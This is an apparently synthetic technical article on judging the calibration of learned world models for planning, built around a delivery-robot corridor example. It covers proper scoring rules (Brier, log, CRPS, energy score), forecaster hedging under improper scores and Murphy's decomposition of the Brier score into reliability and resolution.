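# Evaluating the calibration of learned world models used for planning

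## What a learned world model predicts and how a planner uses it

A learned world model is fitted to recorded experience and gives a probability distribution over what happens next, given the current state of an environment and an action. Its main use is planning. A planner compares actions by their predicted consequences and picks one. With a world model, it can simulate hundreds of courses of action before a robot moves or a program sends a command. Engineers now build such models for robot arms, driving and software that operates web pages.

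The planner weighs each possible outcome by the probability the model gives it, so errors in the probabilities can lead it to choose a worse action. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, collisions should occur in about 10% of the cases where it predicts a 10% chance of one. Checking this is fairly simple for weather forecasts, which don't change the weather, but a planner acts on the model's predictions, and its actions help determine which situations the model must predict next.

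### State, action, transition and reward

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a building every morning and every afternoon. The trip takes 4 minutes through a corridor if it is open and 14 if it is blocked. A longer route always takes 8 minutes. The corridor is blocked on 20% of mornings and 60% of afternoons, and the robot cannot tell whether it is blocked before setting out.

The state describes the situation from which the model predicts, which here is the robot's position and the time of day. The action is the choice of route. The transition distribution, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For the corridor in the morning, it assigns probability 0.8 to arrival after 4 minutes and 0.2 to arrival after 14. For the long way, it assigns probability 1 to arrival after 8 minutes. The reward is a number that measures how good a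 step was, and here it can be minus the minutes taken. A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state, such as "corridor in the morning, long way in the afternoon".

Real systems rarely observe the whole state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore separates the state from the observation, which may reveal only part of it, and lets the policy depend on the full history of observations and actions. The pallet in the corridor is part of the building's state, but the robot observes only the clock. The right forecast for a morning, given only the clock, is 20%.

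Zhu also warns that people use "world model" loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, the term often has a narrower meaning, a learned transition function with a reward predictor attached. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) distinguish such a model from predictors in general because its forecasts depend on the action, it can run forward for many steps, and a downstream component uses the result to make decisions. Calibration for planning concerns models of this narrower kind, and only so far as they give probabilities or samples that can be used to estimate them.

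### Fitting the model to recorded transitions

The training data are a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, set out a method, known as PETS, that still serves as a reference point. They train a neural network to minimise

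$$-\sum_n \log p_\theta(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, a_n),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The sum is large when the network gave low probability to what really followed.

We can fit the corridor example by hand. The robot's log records whether the corridor was blocked on each of 50 morning and 50 afternoon trips. It was blocked on 10 morning trips and 30 afternoon trips, which matches the rates above exactly. For a morning forecast $p$, the sum is $-10\ln p - 40\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 10/50$, or 20%. The same calculation gives 60% for the afternoon. A model without the time of day as an input must use one forecast for all 100 trips, and the best one is 40%.

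When the state is a list of continuous quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, counting no longer works. Chua and colleagues instead have the network output a mean and a variance for each quantity, which describe a bell curve around the expected next state. The loss has two terms. The first is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so the same error raises the loss more when the predicted variance is small. The second is the logarithm of the variance, which penalizes the network for reducing the first term by predicting a large variance.

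### One cycle of model predictive control

Many planners use model predictive control, in which the planner chooses a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the resulting state. One cycle of the version that Chua and colleagues use runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state and draw a batch of candidate action sequences, each a fixed number of steps long.
2. Roll each sequence out. A rollout is a multi-step prediction made by feeding the model's own outputs back into it: sample a next state, treat it as the current one, apply the next action, and so on to the end of the sequence. Because the model is probabilistic, one rollout shows only one possible future, so the planner simulates 20 for every sequence.
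3. Add up the predicted reward along each rollout and average over the 20.
4. Draw further candidates close to the sequences that scored well, and repeat the rollouts. This refinement is the cross-entropy method, and it finds good sequences with fewer wasted samples than blind guessing.
5. Execute the first action of the best sequence, discard the rest, record what happened, and return to step 1.

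The corridor problem has only two candidates and one step. If the model predicts a 20% chance of blockage, then about 4 of 20 simulated corridor trips take 14 minutes and 16 take 4 minutes, an average of 6. The long way takes 8, so the planner sends the robot through the corridor. With a forecast of 60%, the corridor averages 10 minutes and the planner chooses the long way. The corridor's expected time is $4 + 10p$ minutes for a forecast $p$, which equals the long way's 8 minutes at $p = 0.4$.

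Replanning after every action limits the effect of model errors. These errors compound as a rollout gets longer, and replanning starts each new rollout from an observed state instead of a predicted one. The same cycle works without an explicit reward. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a system that plans for robot arms, uses an image of the desired end state as its goal. It searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that image, executes the first one, and then plans again.

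Replanning does not correct a wrong probability that the model predicts again in every cycle. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of −1. An action taken in the good state keeps the system there 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. A model that estimates this probability at 60% predicts an average reward of 0.2, so the planner would prefer any alternative it expects to yield 0.3. If the model assigns the good outcome zero probability, the error can persist because the planner may never try the action and so never record the transitions that would correct the prediction.

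### The main kinds of world model today

The oldest of today's designs work on a state vector, a short list of physical quantities. PETS is one example, and Zidan and colleagues still list it, along with the earlier PILCO, as a standard example of planning with explicit uncertainty. These models output probabilities directly, so their calibration is the easiest to check.

Latent world models compress camera images into a list of learned features and predict how those features will change. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained such predictors, with up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot and used them to plan grasping and lifting on a real arm. RoboJEPA predicts a single next set of features without a probability. Chua and colleagues treat a deterministic network as the special case that puts all its probability on one point. Under that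 interpretation, every RoboJEPA prediction has a probability of 1. Other latent models, such as the Dreamer series, include a random component and can produce several futures from the same start.

Video world models predict the future frames themselves. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 200 works on world models. Its examples of video systems include GameNGen, which simulates the game DOOM at about 20 frames a second, and the Cosmos platform for robots and vehicles. The survey describes current world models as samplers from a learned distribution rather than solvers of physical equations. A user who wants the probability of an event therefore has to generate many videos and count how often it occurs, and those counts may not match real frequencies. Generating video also slows planning. The survey reports that planning took about 16 seconds per action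 with the latent model of V-JEPA 2 and about 4 minutes with a comparable pixel generator.

The review *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) defines language world models as transition models over textual states, which take a state and a candidate action and predict, as text, the resulting web page, terminal output or user reply. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained one on more than 10 million recorded interactions across seven kinds of software environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. It can predict the error message a script will produce before the agent runs the script.

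The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) goes further and treats every language model as a world model whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, or word fragment. This is formally neat but of little help here, because the transition only appends the token, with certainty, and the language model's probabilities describe its own next action. They forecast an environment only when the text to come is the environment's response, as in Qwen-AgentWorld.

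### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of shift

A forecast of 20% can reflect chance in the environment or limited evidence. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. For example, recording a thousand throws of a fair die doesn't make the next throw easier to predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, much as a visitor to an unfamiliar town may not know whether the shops open on Sundays until they check the posted hours. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

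Both kinds of uncertainty are present in the corridor. Even a robot that knew the morning rate exactly could not tell whether the corridor is clear today. The robot also has only an estimate of that rate, since an observed 20% over 50 mornings has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The division between the two kinds depends on what the state contains. If it included the cleaners' timetable, the robot could predict some of what had looked like chance.

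Chua and colleagues separate chance from ignorance by training five networks, each on its own random resample of the log. The spread of outcomes within one network's predictions measures chance, and the disagreement between the networks' averages measures ignorance. On their simulated control tasks, ensembles that represented both kinds of uncertainty earned the most reward, except on the simplest task, and a single network that represented neither did worst. The comparison measured reward, not calibration, so it supports modelling both kinds but does not show that the resulting probabilities were right. They also warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values far from the training data.

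A planner can easily end up far from the training data, because it does not act as the robot did when the log was made. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, break the probability of a recorded transition into factors that show what can change:

$$P(s, a, s') = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,K(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $d$ is how often each state occurs, $\pi$ is the policy, and $K$ is the environment's dynamics. In policy shift, a different policy changes how often states and actions occur, while $K$ stays the same. For example, a driver who leaves the motorway for wet mountain roads will more often need a long distance to stop, though the car brakes as it did before on any given surface. In mechanism change, $K$ itself changes. If the brake pads wear out, the car needs a longer distance to stop on the same road at the same speed.

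If the robot's planner starts making most of its corridor trips in the afternoon, that is a policy shift. The robot runs into more blockages, but the chance of a blockage at a given time of day hasn't changed, so the old log is still valid evidence about both mornings and afternoons. If a new tenant starts stacking boxes in the corridor before noon, the mechanism has changed and the log's morning entries are out of date. Reweighting old records can correct for a policy shift as long as the log covers the situations the new policy reaches, but a mechanism change requires new data or an assumption about how the mechanism has changed.

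### Four models of one corridor

Now let four world models forecast the chance of a blocked corridor. They agree about everything else, including the travel times.

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share of blocked trips | 20% | 60% |
| Model A | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 60% |
| Model C | 5% | 90% |
| Model D | 30% | 38% |

Model A predicts the overall rate at both times of day, as a model with no time-of-day input would. Model B's predictions match the rates in the log. Model C's predictions are close to certainty at both times. Model D's predictions differ in the right direction between morning and afternoon, but only slightly.

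There are four views on what to check before trusting such forecasts. A statistician may grade each forecast against the outcome using a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Malik and colleagues put calibration first, which means that about 60% of trips with a 60% forecast of blockage should meet one. A third view judges the model by decision quality, measured here by the minutes the robot spends on the routes its planner picks. Zidan and colleagues include this test when they ask whether a model supports useful planning. Mittal and Gupta want guaranteed coverage, which requires a prediction set, such as a range of travel times, built to contain the real outcome with a chosen probability, say 90%.

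## Judging forecasts by proper scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a forecast probability with the outcome and returns a number. Meteorologists needed a sound rule early because forecasters had learned to tailor their forecasts to the scoring. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described how a forecaster might state something other than what he believed, because predicting a forecast's effect on the score was often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed asking for probabilities and averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome.

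Brier's original formula adds the squared differences between the forecast probability and the outcome for every class. With two classes, such as rain and no rain, it runs from 0 (best) to 2 and gives twice the Brier score in use today. In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, the best possible score for an unchanging forecast. Forecasting a 100% chance of no rain every time would have been right seven times but scored 0.60.

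Two years later, the statistician I. J. Good introduced the log score in *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992). He suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory.

Training a network can produce the equivalent of hedging, because it moves the network's probabilities towards whatever values improve the score. If the best-scoring probability differs from the true one, training will push the network's forecasts away from the truth.

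### Proper and strictly proper rules

Suppose the corridor is blocked with true probability $q$ and the model reports $p$. Write $S(p,1)$ for the penalty if the corridor turns out to be blocked and $S(p,0)$ for the penalty if it is clear. The expected penalty is

$$\bar S(p;q) = q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

The rule is proper if, for every $q$, reporting $p = q$ minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind their 2007 journal article, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state the definition for rewards instead of penalties and extend it from single probabilities to distributions of any kind.

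For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The reported probability $p$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. The second term is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which remains even if the forecaster knows $q$. On an afternoon when $q = 0.6$, it equals 0.24.

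The expected log score also splits into a part that chance fixes and a part that depends on the report:

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p) = \underbrace{-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}}.$$

Entropy is the penalty that remains when the report is exactly right, about 0.673 on an afternoon. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra penalty for reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the extra penalty is smallest when $p = q$.

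Absolute error, the gap $|p - y|$ between the report and the outcome $y$, is improper, although it looks just as sensible. With $q = 0.6$, its expected value is $0.6(1-p) + 0.4p = 0.6 - 0.2p$, which falls until $p = 1$. A true report of 60% therefore gives an expected error of 0.48, while a false claim of certainty gives only 0.40.

Counting correct calls has a milder defect. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of "blocked", then at $q = 0.6$ every report from 51% to 100% is right equally often. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score and class it as proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probability gets the best expected score, but so does any exaggeration on the same side of 50%.

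Under the Brier score, the expected penalty of a perfectly informed forecaster, plotted against $q$, is the arch $q(1-q)$. The expected penalty of any fixed report $p$ is a straight line in $q$ that touches the arch at $q = p$ and lies above it everywhere else. Any other arch that curves downwards throughout also gives a strictly proper rule, with its tangent lines supplying the penalties, so there are infinitely many such rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this characterization to McCarthy in 1956 for finite sets of outcomes and credits Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version. In 1971, Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

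### The four corridor models, scored

Here are the average penalties of the four models over the robot's 50 morning and 50 afternoon trips. Lower is better in every column.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.480 |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.400 |
| Model C | 5% | 90% | 0.256 | 0.812 | 0.325 |
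| Model D | 30% | 38% | 0.229 | 0.649 | 0.452 |

Both proper scores rank B first. Its expected Brier score of 0.200, the average of 0.16 for mornings and 0.24 for afternoons, is the lowest possible for a model whose only input is the clock. Absolute error ranks C first, even though its forecasts are furthest from the truth on average.

C comes last on both proper scores because of its afternoon forecast. It ranks behind even A, which ignores the time of day. A misses the true rate by 20 percentage points in both the morning and the afternoon, while C misses by 15 in the morning and 30 in the afternoon. Squaring gives the larger miss more weight, so C's average excess over the floor is $(0.0225 + 0.09)/2 = 0.056$, against 0.04 for A. On the log score, C does badly on the 40% of afternoons when the corridor is clear. It gave that outcome a probability of only 10%, for a penalty of 2.30 each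 time, compared with 0.51 for A.

C still separates mornings from afternoons as well as B does. Replacing C's 5% with 20% and its 90% with 60% would produce B's forecasts, but no relabelling could do that for A, because A gives the same number at both times. A proper score grades the probabilities the planner will receive, so a model can score worse than another even when its forecasts carry more information. The discussion of measuring calibration covers how the Brier score splits into separate parts for calibration and information.

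The log in the table matches the true rates exactly, but a fresh sample would be noisier. Under the Brier score, A's lead over C is 0.016, while the standard error of that difference over 100 new trips is about 0.040. It would take about 2,400 trips for the lead to reach two standard errors under the Brier score, and about 270 under the log score. An evaluator who reports average scores to three decimals from a hundred cases should therefore also report the uncertainty of the difference.

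### Why score the whole distribution

The strongest argument for proper scores is that they can compare how far models are from the true probabilities without anyone having to know those probabilities. The evaluator sees only whether the corridor was blocked or clear, but the term $q(1-q)$ is the same for every model on the same trips, so it cancels when one average score is subtracted from another. The difference estimates how much further one model is from the truth than the other. A's score minus B's is 0.04, the square of A's 20-point error.

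A second argument is that the engineer who trains a world model may not know what rewards a planner will later attach to its predictions. Suppose the building manager stops counting minutes and asks only that deliveries arrive within 10 minutes. A model that predicted the average morning time through the corridor, 6 minutes, was good enough for the old task but is misleading for the new one, since 6 is less than 10 and the chance of missing the deadline is 20%. A model with the right distribution serves both tasks without retraining. Lindgren (2026) makes the related point, in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, that scoring rules extend model comparison beyond point predictions by taking the estimated uncertainty into account.

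The same score can be used both to train the model and to grade it. Chua and colleagues fit their networks by minimising the log score summed over transitions. Gneiting and Raftery show that this is one case of a general method, which is to pick a strictly proper rule and choose the parameters with the best average score. If the model can represent the true distribution, the estimates approach it as data accumulate. A proper score is also an average of losses over many possible decision thresholds, so the choice of rule determines which thresholds count most.

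A Brier score of 0.20 is neither good nor bad by itself. B's forecasts, which are perfect given the time of day, score 0.24 on afternoons, while A's poor forecasts score 0.20 on mornings. Gneiting and Raftery therefore restrict direct comparison to models scored on exactly the same situations, since otherwise a forecaster can look good only because its season or location was easy to predict. For world models, this means the same states and actions.

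Forecasters often try to avoid the restriction by using a skill score. This measures a model's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. With A as the reference, B's skill is $(0.240 - 0.200)/0.240$, or 0.17, D's is 0.05 and C's is −0.07. These figures are easier to read and show how much chance remains even for the best model. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when based on a proper rule. For the Brier skill score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

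### Brier score or log score

The two rules rank the four models in the same order overall, but they rank A and C differently on mornings alone. The true rate there is 20%, and C's forecast of 5% gets a better Brier score than A's 40% (0.183 against 0.200) but a worse log score (0.640 against 0.592). The Brier score measures the miss in percentage points, which is 15 for C and 20 for A. The log score is much more sensitive to proportions, and C's forecast is a quarter of the true rate while A's is double.

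This difference grows as events become rarer. Suppose a manoeuvre ends in a collision once in 1,000 times and the model gives the collision a probability of one in 10,000. The tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by less than a tenth of 1%, which no realistic test would detect, but it raises the expected log score by about 18%. The Brier score is therefore a poor guide if the planner is meant partly to avoid collisions.

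The drawback of the log score is that it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty is at most 1. One collision to which the model had given a probability of one in a billion adds 20.7 to the total penalty, as much as 35 average trips by model B, and a single outcome with a stated probability of zero makes the whole average infinite. An infinite penalty is fair when the model really does rule out something that then happens, because a planner that trusts a zero will never guard against the event. But many tiny probabilities result from rounding or a badly fitted tail, and then one recorded transition can decide which of two models wins. Gneiting and Raftery note that others have considered trimmed averages for this reason. The online forecasting notes *Scoring Rules* leave open whether sensitivity at small probabilities is good or bad, since that depends on what the evaluator wants to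 reward.

The other dispute is whether a score should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The log score is local. This matters only when there are more than two outcomes, because with two, one probability fixes the other. Suppose two models each give 50% to the outcome that occurred, but one puts the remaining 50% on a single wrong outcome and the other splits it evenly between two. Their log scores are equal, but in Brier's original form, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.5 and the second 0.375. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when assessing a scientist's conclusions, and he proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule is a version of the log score. Gneiting and Raftery call his premise debatable and point to atmospheric scientists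 who want credit for near misses. Savage proved a uniqueness result for the Brier score. If the penalty for reporting $p$ when the truth is $q$ must equal the penalty for reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$, then for two outcomes it has to be a multiple of $(p-q)^2$.

Symmetry seems a weak reason to prefer a scoring rule for planning, where understating a collision risk has very different consequences from overstating it. The log score is also convenient for sequences, because the log probability of a recorded trajectory is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps. Differences in the total also translate into ratios of probabilities. Over the 100 trips D beats A by 2.4, so the recorded outcomes were $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, times as probable under D as under A. For world models the log score is the better default wherever rare outcomes matter, provided that the evaluator checks the largest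 individual penalties before trusting the average. The Brier score is a useful check on whether a few cases produced the result.

### Scores for continuous states

For a robot arm the next state is a list of positions and speeds, and the model gives a density instead of a probability for each outcome. If the forecast for one quantity is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the observed value is $x$, the log score is

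$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Chua and colleagues' training loss has these same two terms, up to a constant and a factor of 2. The second term grows with the square of the error, so an observation five standard deviations from the mean adds 12.5, and a few such observations can dominate the average.

The formula also assumes a bell curve, which can fit badly. In the corridor example, a morning trip takes either 4 or 14 minutes. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 6 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, so it peaks at a travel time that never occurs. A more flexible model can put ever narrower spikes at exactly 4 and 14 minutes, and since a density has no upper limit, its log score improves without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that density forecasts in a 2005 competition gained from artificially high values at the discrete numbers the targets could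 take. Models can gain in the same way when sensors round their readings.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids densities. Let $F(y)$ be the forecast probability of a value no greater than $y$, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(y)-\mathbf 1\{y\ge x\}\bigr)^2\,dy = \mathbb E|X-x| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

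The first expression adds up the Brier scores of the forecasts "the value will be at most $y$" over every threshold $y$. For the corridor's travel time, the forecasts are uncertain only for thresholds between 4 and 14 minutes, so the CRPS in minutes is 10 times the Brier score, which gives 2.4 for A, 2.0 for B, 2.6 for C and 2.3 for D. The second expression requires only samples, so it suits simulators and video models that can generate futures but cannot compute their densities.

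When the forecast is a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute difference between that value and the observed one, so deterministic and probabilistic models can be scored on the same scale. A model that predicts exactly 4 minutes for every morning trip scores 2.0 on mornings, while B scores 1.6.

Giving credit for near misses also has a drawback. If a trip takes 4 minutes, a model that was certain of 5 gets a CRPS of 1, although it gave the real outcome no probability. A model that gave 50% each to 4 and 14 gets 2.5, a worse score. This is tolerable for travel times, but it may not be for a gripper that stops a millimetre short of a cup, because that millimetre separates a successful grasp from a failed one.

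A further weakness is that the CRPS handles one quantity at a time. The energy score extends it to a whole state vector by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between vectors:

$$\mathrm{ES}(P,x) = \mathbb E\lVert X-x\rVert^{\beta} - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<2,$$

usually with $\beta = 1$. To see the gain, suppose a gripper holding a cup slips 1 cm to the left or 1 cm to the right with equal probability, and the cup always moves with it. One model has this right. Another gives the right chances for each object but treats them as independent, so half its simulated futures have the cup and the gripper moving apart. Scoring the two positions separately, the CRPS is 0.5 for each object under both models and detects nothing. The energy score is 0.71 for the correct model and 0.85 for the other. The log score over the four possible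 outcomes separates them far more widely, 0.69 against 1.39. So the energy score registers the broken dependence, but weakly, and in a long state vector with many quantities an error of this kind could be lost among the rest.

Setting $\beta = 2$ turns the energy score into the squared distance between the observed state and the forecast's mean. This score is proper but no longer strictly proper, because any two forecasts with the same mean receive the same score. Testing a world model only by its mean squared error therefore doesn't evaluate its predicted uncertainty.

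Gneiting and Raftery compared several of these scores on real forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from an ensemble of five simulations started from different estimates of the current weather, much as PETS uses five networks. Across 16,015 records, the ensemble's average had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, while the typical spread among the five simulations was only 2.13, so the true uncertainty was about 1.55 times the ensemble's spread. Gneiting and Raftery centred a bell curve on the ensemble average, set its standard deviation to $r$ times the ensemble's, and checked which $r$ gave the best result under each score.

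| Score | Proper? | Preferred $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | yes | 2.18 |
| Log score | yes | 2.41 |
| Density at the observed value | no | 0.05 |
| Probability within 1 millibar of the observed value | no | 0.02 |

Wider forecasts scored best under all four proper scores. Under the two improper scores, which are intuitively appealing, the best forecasts were almost certain, and meteorologists had used the second of these scores to assess ensembles. The proper scores led to different widths, evidently because the true distribution, which is the best report under each of them, was not among the candidates. A single multiplier cannot correct every case, so the best compromise depends on the score. The log score led to the widest curves, which Gneiting and Raftery attribute to cases where the five simulations agreed closely but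 were all wrong. An ensemble of networks can fail in the same way, and an engineer who tunes its spread will get a different answer depending on the score.

### Likelihoods in different latent spaces

Log scores on physical quantities are comparable only if the units match. Recording a position in metres instead of millimetres lowers the log score by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, without changing the forecast. This is easy to correct for a state vector. Latent world models have no common units, because each learns its own features along with the encoder, the network that turns images into those features.

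If we halve all 100 latent features of a model, in both the encoder and the predictor, every simulated future still corresponds to the same images. But the densities in the smaller space are $2^{100}$ times as high, so the log score falls by 69. The CRPS and the energy score (with $\beta = 1$) halve.

Rescaling is the less serious problem because a correction for scale would remove it. The encoder can also discard information. If it omits the pallet from its description of the corridor, the next latent state becomes easier to predict and the score improves, even though the model has lost the one fact the planner needs. At the extreme, an encoder that maps every image to the same point makes prediction perfect. Models whose encoders keep different information are forecasting different things, so comparing their scores does not meet Gneiting and Raftery's condition that the situations be exactly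 the same.

A fair comparison needs a target defined independently of both models. The evaluator can decode each model's samples into measured quantities, such as the position of the gripper or whether the corridor is blocked, and score those. Decoding adds errors, so the score reflects both the model and its decoder. That is acceptable if the planner uses the same decoder. Latent likelihoods remain useful for comparing predictors that share one frozen encoder.

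### Proper scores as training rewards

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best forecast, but a model trained with limited data and time may miss it in different ways depending on the rule. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, to forecast news events. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a named candidate would win an election, and came with articles published before a cutoff date. They trained the model on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965.

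Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model with five different scoring rules, holding the data, the number of steps and the other settings fixed. For every training question, the model wrote eight lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Each forecast received a score, and training made those that beat the group's average more likely. Two of the rules were the log and Brier scores. A third, the spherical score, divides the probability assigned to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, where $p$ is the forecast probability. The other two came from the Beta family, which lets the designer choose where errors count most. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it near 50%.

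The table shows the results on the 965 test questions, with the log score signed so that lower is better. The last column is the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and observed frequency over ten bins of similar forecasts.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
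| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |

Training with any of the five scoring rules improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. Of the test questions, 28.5% resolved to "yes", so forecasting 28.5% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.204. The choice of rule mattered less than training at all, except for Beta(8,8), which barely changed the calibration error.

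The order of the four better rules is unsettled. The Brier-trained model's small lead on the Brier score disappeared when Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each. The log-trained models then had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Their calibration error was also lower on average, 0.043 against 0.066, though the worst log run had a higher error than the best Brier run. The other three rules had only one seed each, and Beta(2,8) moved into first place on both the Brier and the log score when the test used a single forecast per question instead of five.

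One difference remained after the repetition. In a statistical model of the errors, the Brier-trained forecasts contained more outcome-relevant information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and less random variation. Turtel and colleagues suggest that low variation matters most when someone acts on each forecast individually, as a planner usually does unless it averages several forecasts first. The experiment covers one language model and one set of news questions, and its forecasts don't depend on an action, so it can't show which rule suits a world model. But it is a reason to measure calibration separately after training, even when the training loss was strictly proper.

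## Measuring calibration, and how the measures can mislead

A Brier score combines two different faults: wrong probabilities, as in C, and a failure to separate the cases, as in A. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the two apart in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose the forecasts take $K$ distinct values, and $n_k$ of the $N$ cases receive the forecast $p_k$. Let $o_k$ be the share of those cases in which the event happened, and $\bar o$ the share among all cases. Then

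$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much outcome frequencies differ between groups of cases with different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens.

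The corridor is blocked on 40% of all trips, so uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ for every model. Model A uses the same forecast for every trip, so its resolution is zero. The other three each use one forecast for mornings, when the corridor is blocked on 20% of trips, and another for afternoons, when it is blocked on 60%. Both rates differ from the overall rate by 0.2, so these three models have a resolution of $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

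| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 |
| Model C | 0.056 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.256 |
| Model D | 0.029 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.229 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler derivation. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when the model gave it turns both C and D into B, and replacing every forecast with the overall rate gives A. C's reliability is C's score minus B's, its resolution is A's score minus B's, and the uncertainty is A's score. The subtraction works for any score, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) establishes a decomposition of this kind for proper scores in general. With the log score, reliability is 0.225 for C and 0.062 for D, and resolution is 0.086 for both.

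The subtraction also shows that resolution depends on the reference forecast. Siegert decomposed the CRPS of 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees relative to a forecast based on the previous summer, because temperatures were rising and the previous summer's value already carried some of the information. A world model that predicts the next second of a mostly still scene can likewise seem informative until an evaluator compares it with a forecast that nothing will move.

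The two faults also differ in how easily an engineer can repair them. Zhu and Ebert explain in their notes on forecast verification that a statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. C is therefore more useful than A after recalibration.

### Sharpness and resolution

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, whether or not they are right. One measure is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance the model predicts, which is smaller for sharper forecasts. It is 0.240 for A, 0.200 for B, 0.069 for C and 0.223 for D. C is by far the sharpest model, yet its resolution is the same as B's and D's. An evaluator needs outcomes to compute resolution but not sharpness.

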